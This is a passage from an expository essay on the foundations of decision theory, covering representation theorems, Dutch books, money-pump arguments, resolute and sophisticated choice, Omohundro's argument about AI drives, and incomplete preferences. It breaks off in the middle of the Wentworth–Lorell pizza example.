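2. Put the different desirability scales together. Suppose that X and X′ score 10 and 0 on the supposition of one box, and Y and Y′ score 3 and 1 on the supposition of two. If the agent finds X under the first supposition exactly as good as Y under the second, and X′ exactly as good as Y′, then multiplying the second scale by 5 and subtracting 5 aligns it with the first. Two matching points are enough. Joyce assumes that any two scales overlap, or are linked by a chain of scales that do.

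He also assumes that supposing something changes the agent's beliefs but not her basic desires, so a completely specified outcome is equally good under every supposition. The result is a unique probability function for each supposition and a single utility scale for all of them.

The theorem leaves open what kind of supposing the agent does. Imagine that the player initially thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. Her probabilities for the four possibilities are as follows.

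| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Two boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

To suppose evidentially that she takes two boxes, she discards the top row and rescales the bottom one, so the probability of a full box is 0.005/0.5, or 1%. To suppose it causally, she can move the probability of each possibility in the top row to the most similar one in the bottom row, an operation Lewis called imaging. The contents of the box stay the same when she imagines acting differently, so the 0.495 for a full box in the top row moves to a full box in the bottom row. The probability of a full box is then 0.495 + 0.005, or 0.5. Imaging gives expected utilities of 501,000 for taking two boxes and 500,000 for taking one.

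Joyce's theorem represents evidential theory when extra conditions make the suppositions evidential, and causal theory when they make the suppositions causal. He concludes that the two theories share an account of value and disagree only about which beliefs an agent should use to assess her acts. That seems right, and it means that evidential theory is no longer the only one with a satisfactory representation theorem. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer causal suppositions, and its axioms require even more preferences that choices cannot reveal. For example, the player can never choose between "the box is full, supposing I take one" and "the box is full, supposing I take two".

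### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, February 2025) centers on the distinction between representing an agent and advising her. It calls a way of describing beliefs, desires and preferences a framework, and a way of selecting an act a decision rule. Jeffrey and Bolker supply a framework, and an agent described within it may follow either the evidential or the causal decision rule. An objection to taking one box in Newcomb's problem is therefore not by itself an objection to ranking events as Jeffrey and Bolker do.

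They begin their case for the framework with the idea that an agent is part of the physical world and should be able to think of herself that way. They draw two requirements from this idea. Richness requires the theory to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, such as "I will pick up the pen" and propositions about what she will believe tomorrow. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever she is certain cannot happen.

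Savage's framework assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, so the agent has no degree of belief that she will, say, pick up a pen. It also requires her to rank impossible acts. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework assigns probabilities to her own acts and leaves out the impossible ones.

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replied that Savage's framework can be rich too, if we stretch the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". We could let a state specify whether the agent picks up the pen. But Savage's acts assign an outcome to every state, so the act of leaving the pen would need an outcome in the state where she picks it up. Making the framework richer in this way would add more impossible combinations.

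Another commenter suggested that austerity is hard to reconcile with counterfactual reasoning, since people often consider what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though they are certain that they did not. A coauthor of the essay accepted that a strong version of austerity excludes some counterfactuals and called this an advantage, arguing that much apparently counterfactual thinking is really about the future. Suppose someone has to choose between rooms A and B, one of which contains $100, and will then face a series of similar choices. She enters A, finds nothing and says that she should have entered B. If the contents of these rooms help predict those of the next pair, the useful part of her remark is what it implies about which room to try next.

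The author conceded that not every useful counterfactual can be reinterpreted like this, and that some causal theories formulated in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework may violate a strict version of austerity. The commenter was more worried about a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In the version Demski describes in *coherent care*, the player sees that the large box is empty. The predictor would have filled it for anyone who would leave the small box behind even on seeing the large one empty. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, she should take the small box, since she knows that the large one is empty. Demski favours a theory that evaluates whole policies while still treating a full box as possible, and under that theory she should leave the small box. An austere agent who has seen the empty box no longer treats a full one as possible. If she will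 never face such a choice again, the counterfactual can't be about a future case either.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Before she acts, an agent usually regards all her options as possible, and austerity allows her to rank them. But Jeffrey's framework also requires her to assign each option a probability. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that she cannot rationally do so while she is still deciding, a view usually summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi responds to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had distinguished a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives no option a probability of one or zero, and the strong thesis is that she gives her options no probabilities at all. If the strong thesis is true, the desirability of an act is undefined while the agent is deciding, which is when she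 needs it, and richness requires probabilities that she ought not to have.

Levi's main argument is that such probabilities would make the theory of rational choice vacuous. If an agent assigns them and is certain that she will choose rationally, then she is certain that she will not take any irrational option, so no irrational option is a serious possibility for her. Every option still open to her is rational, so a rule for choosing among them excludes nothing.

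In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek denies several steps of this argument. A rational person may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she has no doubt, she may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then the others remain possible for her. Someone who is certain that she will not order white wine can still order it.

Another argument against assigning probabilities to one's own choices assumes that probabilities are betting rates. If a diner stands to win £100 by ordering red wine, she will probably order it, so her willingness to take the bet doesn't measure how likely she previously thought she was to order it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. This is a reason not to measure these probabilities with bets, but it doesn't show that they don't exist.

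Huw Price argues that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. But Hájek observes that she knows how she has chosen before and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. While deciding, she can also judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

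He also shows that the gaps would spread to other events. If a man believes that his wife will worry exactly if he goes to Iraq, he cannot have a probability for her worrying without having the same probability for his going. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. If p is the player's probability of taking one box, her probability that the closed box is full must be 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). If her probability that it is full is 0.892, then p is 0.9. Unless she gives up her view of the predictor's accuracy, she cannot have a probability for the box being full without having one for her own choice.

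This seems a strong reason to reject the thesis, at least in its general form. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott likewise argues that agents can have degrees of belief about the acts they are considering. He thinks this is a problem for philosophers who use theorems like Savage's to define degrees of belief, and a bigger problem for those who use them to argue that degrees of belief should be probabilities.

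Price has since suggested that a deliberating agent may have these probabilities but that they play no part in guiding her decision. Evidential theory could accept something close to this, because an act's probability, if greater than zero, cancels out of the act's desirability. For example, the desirability of taking one box depends on how likely a full box is given that she takes one, and stays at 990,000 whether she thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to take one.

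### When an option has no chance of being taken

Suppose the player has decided to take both boxes and is certain that she will. "I take two boxes" then has probability 1, and its desirability equals that of the certain event. "I take one box" has probability 0, so Jeffrey's ratio becomes 0/0 and its desirability is undefined. She can no longer judge that taking one box would have been better news, although that judgement seems as reasonable as it was before she decided.

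Jeffrey replied that we should distinguish an agent's desirabilities before the decision from those she has afterwards. This lets her say that she is better or worse off for having decided as she did. Joyce objects that the distinction still doesn't let her compare the rejected options with each other. If she thinks A better than B and B better than C, she may therefore be sure that she will do A, but she should still be able to think B better than C.

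He solves this by treating conditional probability as basic, using functions named after Alfréd Rényi and Karl Popper. The probability of a full box given that the player takes one can then be 0.99 even when she is certain that she will take two, and the desirability of taking one box is again 990,000. Joyce's theorem, unlike Bolker's, covers desirabilities of this kind. However, this solution conflicts with austerity, because the agent again has preferences about events she is certain will not happen.

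The difficulty can also arise before a decision. Demski points out in *coherent care* that if an agent's beliefs must match what it will actually do, they must assign probability zero to every act it will not choose. Evidential theory then cannot evaluate those acts, so it cannot compare them with the one the agent chooses.

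## Arguments that incoherent preferences lead to loss

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms uses examples in which someone who violates an axiom accepts bets or trades that leave her worse off than she needed to be, whatever happens. The strength of such an example depends on what she knows about her later choices when she makes her first choice, and on whether she keeps to her plans.

### Dutch books

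Suppose the walker believes to degree 0.4 that it will rain and to degree 0.4 that it won't, and uses these numbers as prices. She will sell two tickets for 40 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who buys both pays her 80 cents and collects a dollar whether or not it rains, so the walker loses 20 cents. If she had believed each to degree 0.6, the bookmaker could have sold her both tickets for 60 cents each and made the same profit.

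Bets that guarantee a loss in this way are called a Dutch book. A person is open to one if and only if their prices violate the laws of probability. The argument therefore supports the claim that degrees of belief should be probabilities, but not independence or any other condition on how an agent ranks outcomes.

The argument assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price. Someone who judges bets by their lowest possible chance of winning, as many people seem to with Ellsberg's urn, doesn't do this. If she thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, she will pay up to 40 cents for either ticket but won't sell either for less than 60. Her lowest chances for rain and no rain add to 0.8, like the walker's degrees of belief, but no bookmaker can make a sure profit from her. The argument also assumes that the agent values two bets together at the sum of their separate prices. The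 walker could avoid the loss by refusing to sell the second ticket once she has sold the first.

A third assumption, that she values small sums of money in proportion to their size, is easier to drop. Suppose every ticket wins the same prize, and an urn holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green balls. The walker finds a ticket on rain exactly as good as one on red, and a ticket on no rain exactly as good as one on blue. She starts with both weather tickets, so she is certain to win the prize. If she swaps each for the ticket she finds equally good, her chance falls to 80%. She would presumably refuse the two swaps if she considered them together, which suggests that her judgements conflict even if no bookmaker exploits them.

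### A cycle of three contracts

Preferences that form a cycle lead to a similar loss through trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from the 1950s. A dean has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The new recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gets more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because it pays a lot more. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

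The recruit was myopic, meaning that he treated each choice as if it were the only one he would ever face. A sophisticated agent predicts what he will do later and takes it into account. *Risk*, a chapter of Schwarz's course notes, shows that foresight stops this pump. Suppose the recruit knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. He can reason backwards from the last one:

1. If he held B at the third offer, he would pay to get A back.
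2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A and $60 poorer. He would rather keep C, having spent only $20, so he would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C and $20 poorer. He prefers that to A, so he accepts.

He has paid once, for a contract he prefers to the one he had.

He does lose money in a different series of offers, described in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020), where the exploiter asks for money first. The dean offers to let the recruit keep A and end the meeting for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. He would accept the last offer, so refusing the second means getting C. Since he prefers B to C, he would accept B. So if he doesn't pay at the start, he will end up with B. He prefers A to B by more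 than $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Someone who preferred A to both B and C would have refused all three.

An earlier pump of this kind worked only if the agent kept trusting his own rationality even after making choices that only an irrational agent would make. In this pump he pays at the first step, which ends the decision problem, so the argument needs to assume only that he is rational at points he could reach by choosing rationally. It also assumes that he knows the whole series of offers, since losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational, and that if he prefers one thing to another, he would pay at least a little to get it instead.

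Not all intransitive preferences form a cycle. Suppose the recruit preferred A to B and B to C but was indifferent between A and C. If we reduce the salary in A by a few dollars, he should still prefer it to B, but he should prefer C to it. His preferences among B, C and the lower-paid A then form a cycle, which the dean can exploit.

### A change of mind after the wheel stops

The money pump for independence involves chance as well as trades. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so her preferences violate independence.

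Suppose she is about to spin a wheel that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where she will toss a coin for $3 million. Once there, she may swap the toss for a certain $1 million. Before the spin, she can pay $100 to give up the right to swap.

```
Before the spin
|-- Pay $100 to give up the swap
|   |-- wheel wins (2/3):  coin toss for $3 million, less $100
|   `-- wheel loses (1/3): nothing, less $100
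`-- Pay nothing
    |-- wheel wins (2/3):  choose again  <-- she changes her mind here
    |   |-- keep the coin toss for $3 million
    |   `-- swap it for $1 million
    `-- wheel loses (1/3): nothing
```

Before the spin, she wants to keep the toss if she wins the spin, because that plan gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. But she can foresee that if she does win, she will take a certain million over the toss. Paying nothing therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, while paying $100 gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less the fee. She prefers the second, so she pays. However the wheel and the coin come out, she has $100 less than if she had paid nothing and kept the toss.

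This example shows only that mixing in a third lottery should not reverse a preference. As Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, versions of independence differ in what they contribute to the theorem and how much their defence requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires that mixing should not turn a preference into indifference. Suppose the player prefers the million to the toss, but is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of the million and a two-in-three chance of the toss. If we take a few dollars off the million, she should still prefer it to the toss, but she should now prefer the chance of the toss to the chance of the slightly smaller million. This reverses her preference, so the pump applies. This step relies on transitivity, and the whole defence also relies on completeness, since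 otherwise she might neither prefer one chance to the other nor be indifferent.

People with Allais's preferences need not reverse a preference in this way, but Gustafsson adapts an argument of Raiffa's to show that they can lose money too. They prefer option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3. Suppose such a person holds a package that gives her option 3 if a fair coin lands heads and option 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, she will be offered the chance to exchange option 3 for option 4, or option 2 for option 1, for two francs, and she would accept either offer. But the exchanges leave her overall chances before the toss unchanged, at 5% for 500 million, 50% for 100 million and 45% for nothing. So before the toss she would pay one franc to cancel the offers, although she could keep the package for nothing by refusing them after the toss. The argument assumes that she prefers losing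 one franc to losing two when the chances are otherwise the same. Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents who violate continuity. Someone who accepts no risk of death for small gains will pay a fixed sum to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk, and the same sum to eliminate a one-in-a-billion risk. An exploiter can therefore collect the money in return for almost nothing. But the agent's risk of death does fall slightly, so she has not followed a dominated strategy.

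### Who escapes which pump

A myopic player ignores her later choice, so she doesn't pay $100 to give up the swap. If she wins the spin, she takes the million. Before the spin she would have preferred the plan of keeping the toss, but that plan doesn't dominate her actual one, because taking the million leaves her better off whenever the coin would have come up tails.

She loses money on a different pair of offers. She starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if the wheel wins. Before the spin, a trader offers to replace the $1 million prize with the toss for a fee of $100. If the wheel wins, he offers to change it back for another $100. She accepts each offer she gets, so she ends up with what she had at first, less $200 if the wheel wins and $100 if it loses. A sophisticated player foresees that she would change back, so she refuses the first offer.

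In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen described a third kind of agent, the resolute agent, who chooses a plan for the whole series at the start and carries it out, even at points where she would otherwise have chosen differently. The resolute player keeps her right to swap but doesn't use it, and the resolute recruit refuses all the dean's offers, as he planned. A plan is not enough without this commitment. If the recruit plans to stop at B but reconsiders when he gets there, he will pay to swap B for A.

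| Offers | Myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, with a fee for each swap | loses | escapes | escapes |
| Contracts, with the $20 demand first | escapes | loses | escapes |
| Wheel, with a fee to change before and after the spin | loses | escapes | escapes |
| Wheel, with a fee to give up the swap | escapes | loses | escapes |

Even expected-utility maximisers cannot always avoid dominated strategies if a series of offers never ends. Suppose a trader keeps offering an agent another pound, but if she never stops accepting, he takes everything back and charges her a fee. Wherever she stops, she could have stopped one offer later and been a pound richer. Gustafsson concludes that an agent shows irrationality by paying an exploiter for something she could have kept for free, not merely by missing a sure benefit. An expected-utility maximiser with foresight can still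 avoid such payments.

### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. It starts from a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plans it makes, and consequentialism here means that its choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. A resolute agent keeps dynamic consistency but drops consequentialism. Because it never acts on a change of mind, nobody can charge it for abandoning its plan.

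The essay originally claimed that sophisticated choice was equally safe. In a comment, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated agents still pay for things they could have had for free, and the essay's author added a note accepting the correction.

Garrabrant's example of a couple choosing where to live makes resolute choice look attractive. They plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job in California, but if no offer comes and they consider only what is still possible, they will choose Boston. A sophisticated couple who foresaw this might pay a deposit in Atlanta to commit themselves. A couple who still give weight to the chance Bob had of getting the job can keep to the plan without a deposit. In a comment that the essay quotes, Garrabrant makes the broader claim that, as far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that an agent who observes something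 stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently.

The essay's own main example, ergodicity economics, is less convincing. In this approach, an agent chooses whatever makes its wealth grow fastest over time. A commenter pointed out that when bets multiply wealth, this amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies independence. The author replied that the approach uses a different formula for bets that add to wealth, so the part that two gambles have in common can change how the agent ranks them.

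Gustafsson replies to resolute choice by asking what the player prefers after a winning spin. If she still prefers the million, all things considered, then she acts against her preference by keeping the toss. Her plan's advantage before the spin is no longer a reason to follow it, because she no longer faces the risk that made it attractive. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences so that she now prefers the toss, she has escaped only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to criticise. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". The plan might instead make her unable to swap, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. That would be an extra option that the original problem did not include, and someone could charge her for it.

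She might instead say that she cares about keeping to her plans, so that a million won by breaking one is a different outcome from a million won another way. Gustafsson answers that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that caring about an opportunity that has gone is like caring about a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

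The essay responds that a resolute agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so she neither acts against them nor changes them. The two sides now seem to disagree about independence itself. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational for an agent to choose depends only on the options she can still reach, which is very close to Hammond's consequentialism. Someone who thinks the risk of losing at the wheel should affect her choice before the spin may well think it should also affect her choice afterwards.

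An agent that keeps to its plans avoids these pumps whether or not it is rational to do so, so we don't have to settle that question to know who will lose money. Arif Ahmed makes a similar point about agents with cyclic preferences who refuse to take a first step that may lead to a result they would not have chosen from the full list. He says they avoid exploitation even if their refusal is irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking which preferences are rational. He also sees no problem in the evidence that real people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely, because if they change their preferences to avoid it, they have learned the argument's lesson.

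### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result that connects avoidable loss with expected utility and does not involve trades. Suppose an agent must choose an option without knowing which of two states is actual. The table gives each option's utility in each state, and the average of the two if the states have equal weight.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
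|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Among the first three options, neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) dominates (4, 4), since each is worse in one of the states. But the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). This mixture has an expected payoff of 5 in both states, so it dominates (4, 4). No weighting of the states makes (4, 4) best either. If state 1 has weight w, (10, 0) scores 10w and (0, 10) scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, while (4, 4) always scores 4.

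With the fourth option on the menu, no option or mixture of options dominates (6, 6). It is the best option for any weight on state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6.

The complete class theorem generalises this. If there are finitely many options and states, and the agent may also choose at random among the options, then an option is undominated exactly when it has the highest expected utility for some positive weights on the states that add up to 1. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because anything that dominated the option would have higher expected utility for any positive weights.

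The other direction has a geometric proof. Plot each option as a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. The options and their mixtures fill a polygon. Every point that dominates (6, 6) lies above it, to its right or both, and none of these points are in the polygon. We can therefore draw a straight line through (6, 6) that separates them from the polygon. One such line is x + y = 12. Since x and y have equal coefficients, each state gets a weight of one half. A line with a different slope would give different weights.

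Wald's theorem starts from numerical utilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had to derive. It also assumes that the value of a coin toss is the average of the utilities it might yield, which is expected utility theory for known chances. In the earlier example of Buchak's theory, the agent squares the chance of the better prize, so she values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 2.5. The coin toss is then worse for her than (4, 4) in both states, and we can't use the theorem to defend independence against her. The theorem supports using probabilities for the states, once we have accepted expected utility for coins.

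Even then, we learn little from a single choice. An agent who always picks the option with the best worst case would also choose (6, 6). But suppose we offer her a choice between (6, 6) and (10, 5), and then, with the same two states, a choice between (6, 6) and (5, 10). She picks (6, 6) both times. The first choice requires a weight of at most 0.2 on state 1 and the second a weight of at most 0.2 on state 2, so no weights fit both. If the payoffs add up, she gets (12, 12), while the other two options would have given her (15, 15). She could have avoided this loss, without adopting any weights, by applying her rule to both choices together.

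The weights also need not match the agent's own beliefs. Suppose she is 99% confident of state 1 but picks (0, 10) from the original four. By her own probabilities, this has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with 9.9 for (10, 0). It is still undominated, because it would be best for someone who was 99% confident of state 2. If the list of states is long enough, almost any option is undominated. For example, hopping to work on one leg is the best choice in a state where a stranger will reward the commuter for it.

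### Omohundro's derivation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the idea of exploitation to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) states that, by the expected utility theorem, any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence). Otherwise it is vulnerable to exploitation, which means losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. The talk's first example is a circular preference. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also begins its case for expected utility with circular preferences. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improving systems converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work because, whatever they are like at first,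 they will look for their own vulnerabilities and remove them.

Since the theorem doesn't concern exploitation, Omohundro needs a separate money pump for each axiom, along with the assumptions each pump requires. The pump for independence doesn't work against resolute agents, and the pump for continuity doesn't produce a sure loss. Bayes' rule also needs its own argument, since the walker's Dutch book concerned only her beliefs at a single time.

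An agent can also be open to exploitation without being exploited. The dean can profit from the recruit only if he knows about the cycle and controls the offers. A system that rarely meets anyone in that position might lose less by keeping the cycle than by using resources to find and remove it.

Finally, a system that does lose resources may not respond by adopting a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* accepts that the theorem shows such systems can be exploited, but points out that it does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. The system would have to notice the problem, be able to change its preferences, and favour doing so over other remedies. The recruit could instead refuse to deal with the dean, or keep to a plan. He could also break the cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, but the contract he then ranked first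 would depend on which preference he reversed, and Omohundro's argument gives him no way to choose which one to reverse.

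## Incomplete preferences and the dispute over coherence theorems

No utility function can represent incomplete preferences, and Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Yet completeness may be the hardest of the four axioms to defend. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of them, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) starts from that passage.

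### Telling a gap from indifference

The choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album comes from Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*. A collector who still has no preference when the egg comes with a dollar has a preferential gap, because transitivity would require an indifferent collector to prefer the egg with the dollar. Making an option slightly worse also distinguishes a gap from indifference, since an indifferent collector would prefer the album to the egg with a small scratch.

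She can have a gap even if some changes would close it. Adding a million dollars to the egg, for example, might well give her a preference. The test requires only one improvement that she values and that still leaves her without a preference.

She notices the dollar when she compares the Fabergé egg with a dollar to the egg without one, so the dollar is not too small for her to notice next to an egg. The test would probably give the same result with a hundred dollars.

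*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* proposes a different test, by which a person is indecisive between two options exactly when she would strictly prefer to postpone the choice. The test suits someone who expects reflection to help, but it would miss a collector who is sure she will never be able to compare the two, since she gains nothing by waiting.

### A loss the agent is free to avoid

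The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The collector prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the other two. She starts with A and knows that a trader will make two offers.

```
She holds the egg and a dollar
|-- keep them:                       A  (egg and a dollar)
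`-- swap them for the album
    |-- keep the album:              B  (album)
    `-- swap the album for the egg:  A- (egg alone)
```

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she ends up with only the egg, when she could have kept the dollar too. If she tossed a coin to decide on each offer, she would accept both a quarter of the time.

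The recruit with three contracts was in a worse position because he strictly preferred what the dean offered him at each step and could have refused only by acting against a preference. The collector can refuse either offer without acting against any of her preferences, so they permit the loss but don't require it. Still, her preferences would be defective if they gave her no way to rule the loss out.

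### Never accept less than you turned down

Thornley proposes a policy he calls the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the collector may keep the album but may not swap it for A−. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference.

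In his proof, an agent can either take A or go on to choose between B and C, which can now be any outcomes.

1. If B and C were both worse than A, the agent would have foreseen this and taken A. So if it has moved on, at least one of them is not worse than A.
2. Suppose the policy now makes it act against a preference. Then the policy must rule out one option, say B, because B is worse than A, and leave only C, which is worse than B.
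3. By transitivity, C is worse than A. So B and C are both worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The argument extends to larger menus, because whenever the policy forbids an option, it also forbids every worse option.

The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from its later choices. Without transitivity, the policy can force an agent to act against a preference. For example, if the recruit has turned down the full professorship, the policy forbids him to take the associate post, which he likes less. He is left with the assistant post, even though he prefers the associate post.

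Without advance knowledge, the policy may forbid every option the agent has left. Suppose the collector gives up A for the album, but the trader then takes the album back and leaves her a choice between the egg alone and nothing, both of which are worse than A. Thornley answers that we should blame such a loss on her ignorance, not on her preferences. That seems fair, although the policy would need an exception for such cases.

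*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that some authors reject reasoning backwards as a principle for choosing over time. The proof needs this principle only in step 1, where the agent avoids moving on to a menu whose options are all worse than what it has.

### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's proof deals with known outcomes. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extended the result to uncertain ones and replaced the assumption of transitivity with a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. Under this condition, no chain of weak preferences may lead back to its starting point if one of its links is strict.

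Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent should discard every option that is worse than another on the menu, then anything it finds exactly as good as a discarded option. Petersen's rule applies this to whole plans and adds a tiebreaker. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent may not pick one if another was more choiceworthy earlier. When the collector holds the album, both keeping it and swapping it for the egg are acceptable. But only the egg was worse than something she could have had at the start, so she keeps the album. Because the tiebreaker applies only among acceptable plans, it still leaves her something to choose.

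The results depend on how the agent plans. Here a naive agent is one that picks an acceptable plan at every step without predicting whether it will stick to that plan.

| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Myopic | Under certainty, no money pump can force it into a loss, even with Bradley's simpler rule |
| Naive | It avoids dominated plans under certainty, and also under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
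| Sophisticated | It avoids dominated plans under certainty and uncertainty, without that restriction |
| Resolute | It avoids them automatically, because it carries out a plan that was undominated at the start |

The tiebreaker matters for the sophisticated agent, since Petersen shows that Bradley's rule alone would not always protect it.

The theorems for uncertain outcomes apply to agents whose incomplete preferences could be completed in a way that satisfies Bolker's axioms. Such an agent resembles a committee of expected-utility maximisers that prefers one event to another only when its members agree. Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same over time and that it values a plan involving chance by averaging over what might happen. So the theorems show that an agent can drop completeness without risking a dominated plan if it keeps the rest of the theory, but not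 that it could drop the other axioms too.

Dropping completeness but keeping the rest of the theory can violate a principle that sounds hard to deny. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes that if you prefer one gamble to another, some possible result of the first must be better than some possible result of the second. The charity director who cannot compare teaching people to read with helping them live to sixty can violate this principle. Suppose she gives literacy anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the weight, and longer life the rest. She can teach one person and save one, or toss a coin between teaching three and saving three. On every weighting, the toss is worth 1.5 and the sure option 1, so she prefers the toss. But she doesn't prefer either of its results to the sure option, because teaching three is worth only 0.75 if literacy gets a quarter of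 the weight, and saving three is worth only 0.75 if literacy gets three quarters.

The paper proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. The conflict doesn't let anyone take the director's money, but anyone who defends incomplete preferences has to give up either this principle or independence, both of which are plausible. An expected-utility maximiser can keep both.

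### Choices that depend on the past

Under Thornley's policy, two people with the same preferences may choose differently from the same menu. A collector who inherited the album may swap it for the egg, but one who traded the egg and a dollar for the album may not. This violates the principle that Hammond called consequentialism, on which only what is still possible should matter. It also looks like caring about a sunk cost, which was Gustafsson's complaint about resolute agents.

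Thornley replies that the past has a smaller role here. An agent that uses resolute choice to escape a money pump for cyclic preferences must at some point choose what it likes less. An agent with incomplete preferences never has to, because its past only settles choices between options when it prefers neither. This answers the charge that the agent acts against its preferences. If the collector has no preference between keeping the album and swapping it, she does not seem to violate any preference by basing her choice on a lost opportunity, though some may still find this odd.

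The policy does require memory. An agent that forgot what it had turned down could lose the dollar without noticing.

### John and David order a pizza

John Wentworth once argued that a system with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable and is best thought of as a committee of agents, each with its own utility function. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that such a system does better by completing its preferences.

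Their example is a shared pizza. They give the toppings the following utilities.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. For the pair, pepperoni is better than mushroom and anchovy is comparable to neither, which is the same structure as in the egg example. Wentworth and Lorell call this structure strong incompleteness. They show that without it, one can treat every lack of preference as indifference and assign utilities accordingly.

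Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom or an anchovy pizza. If it is mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if it is anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. They have four possible plans.

| Plan | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
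| Accept both swaps | 2 | 2.5 |

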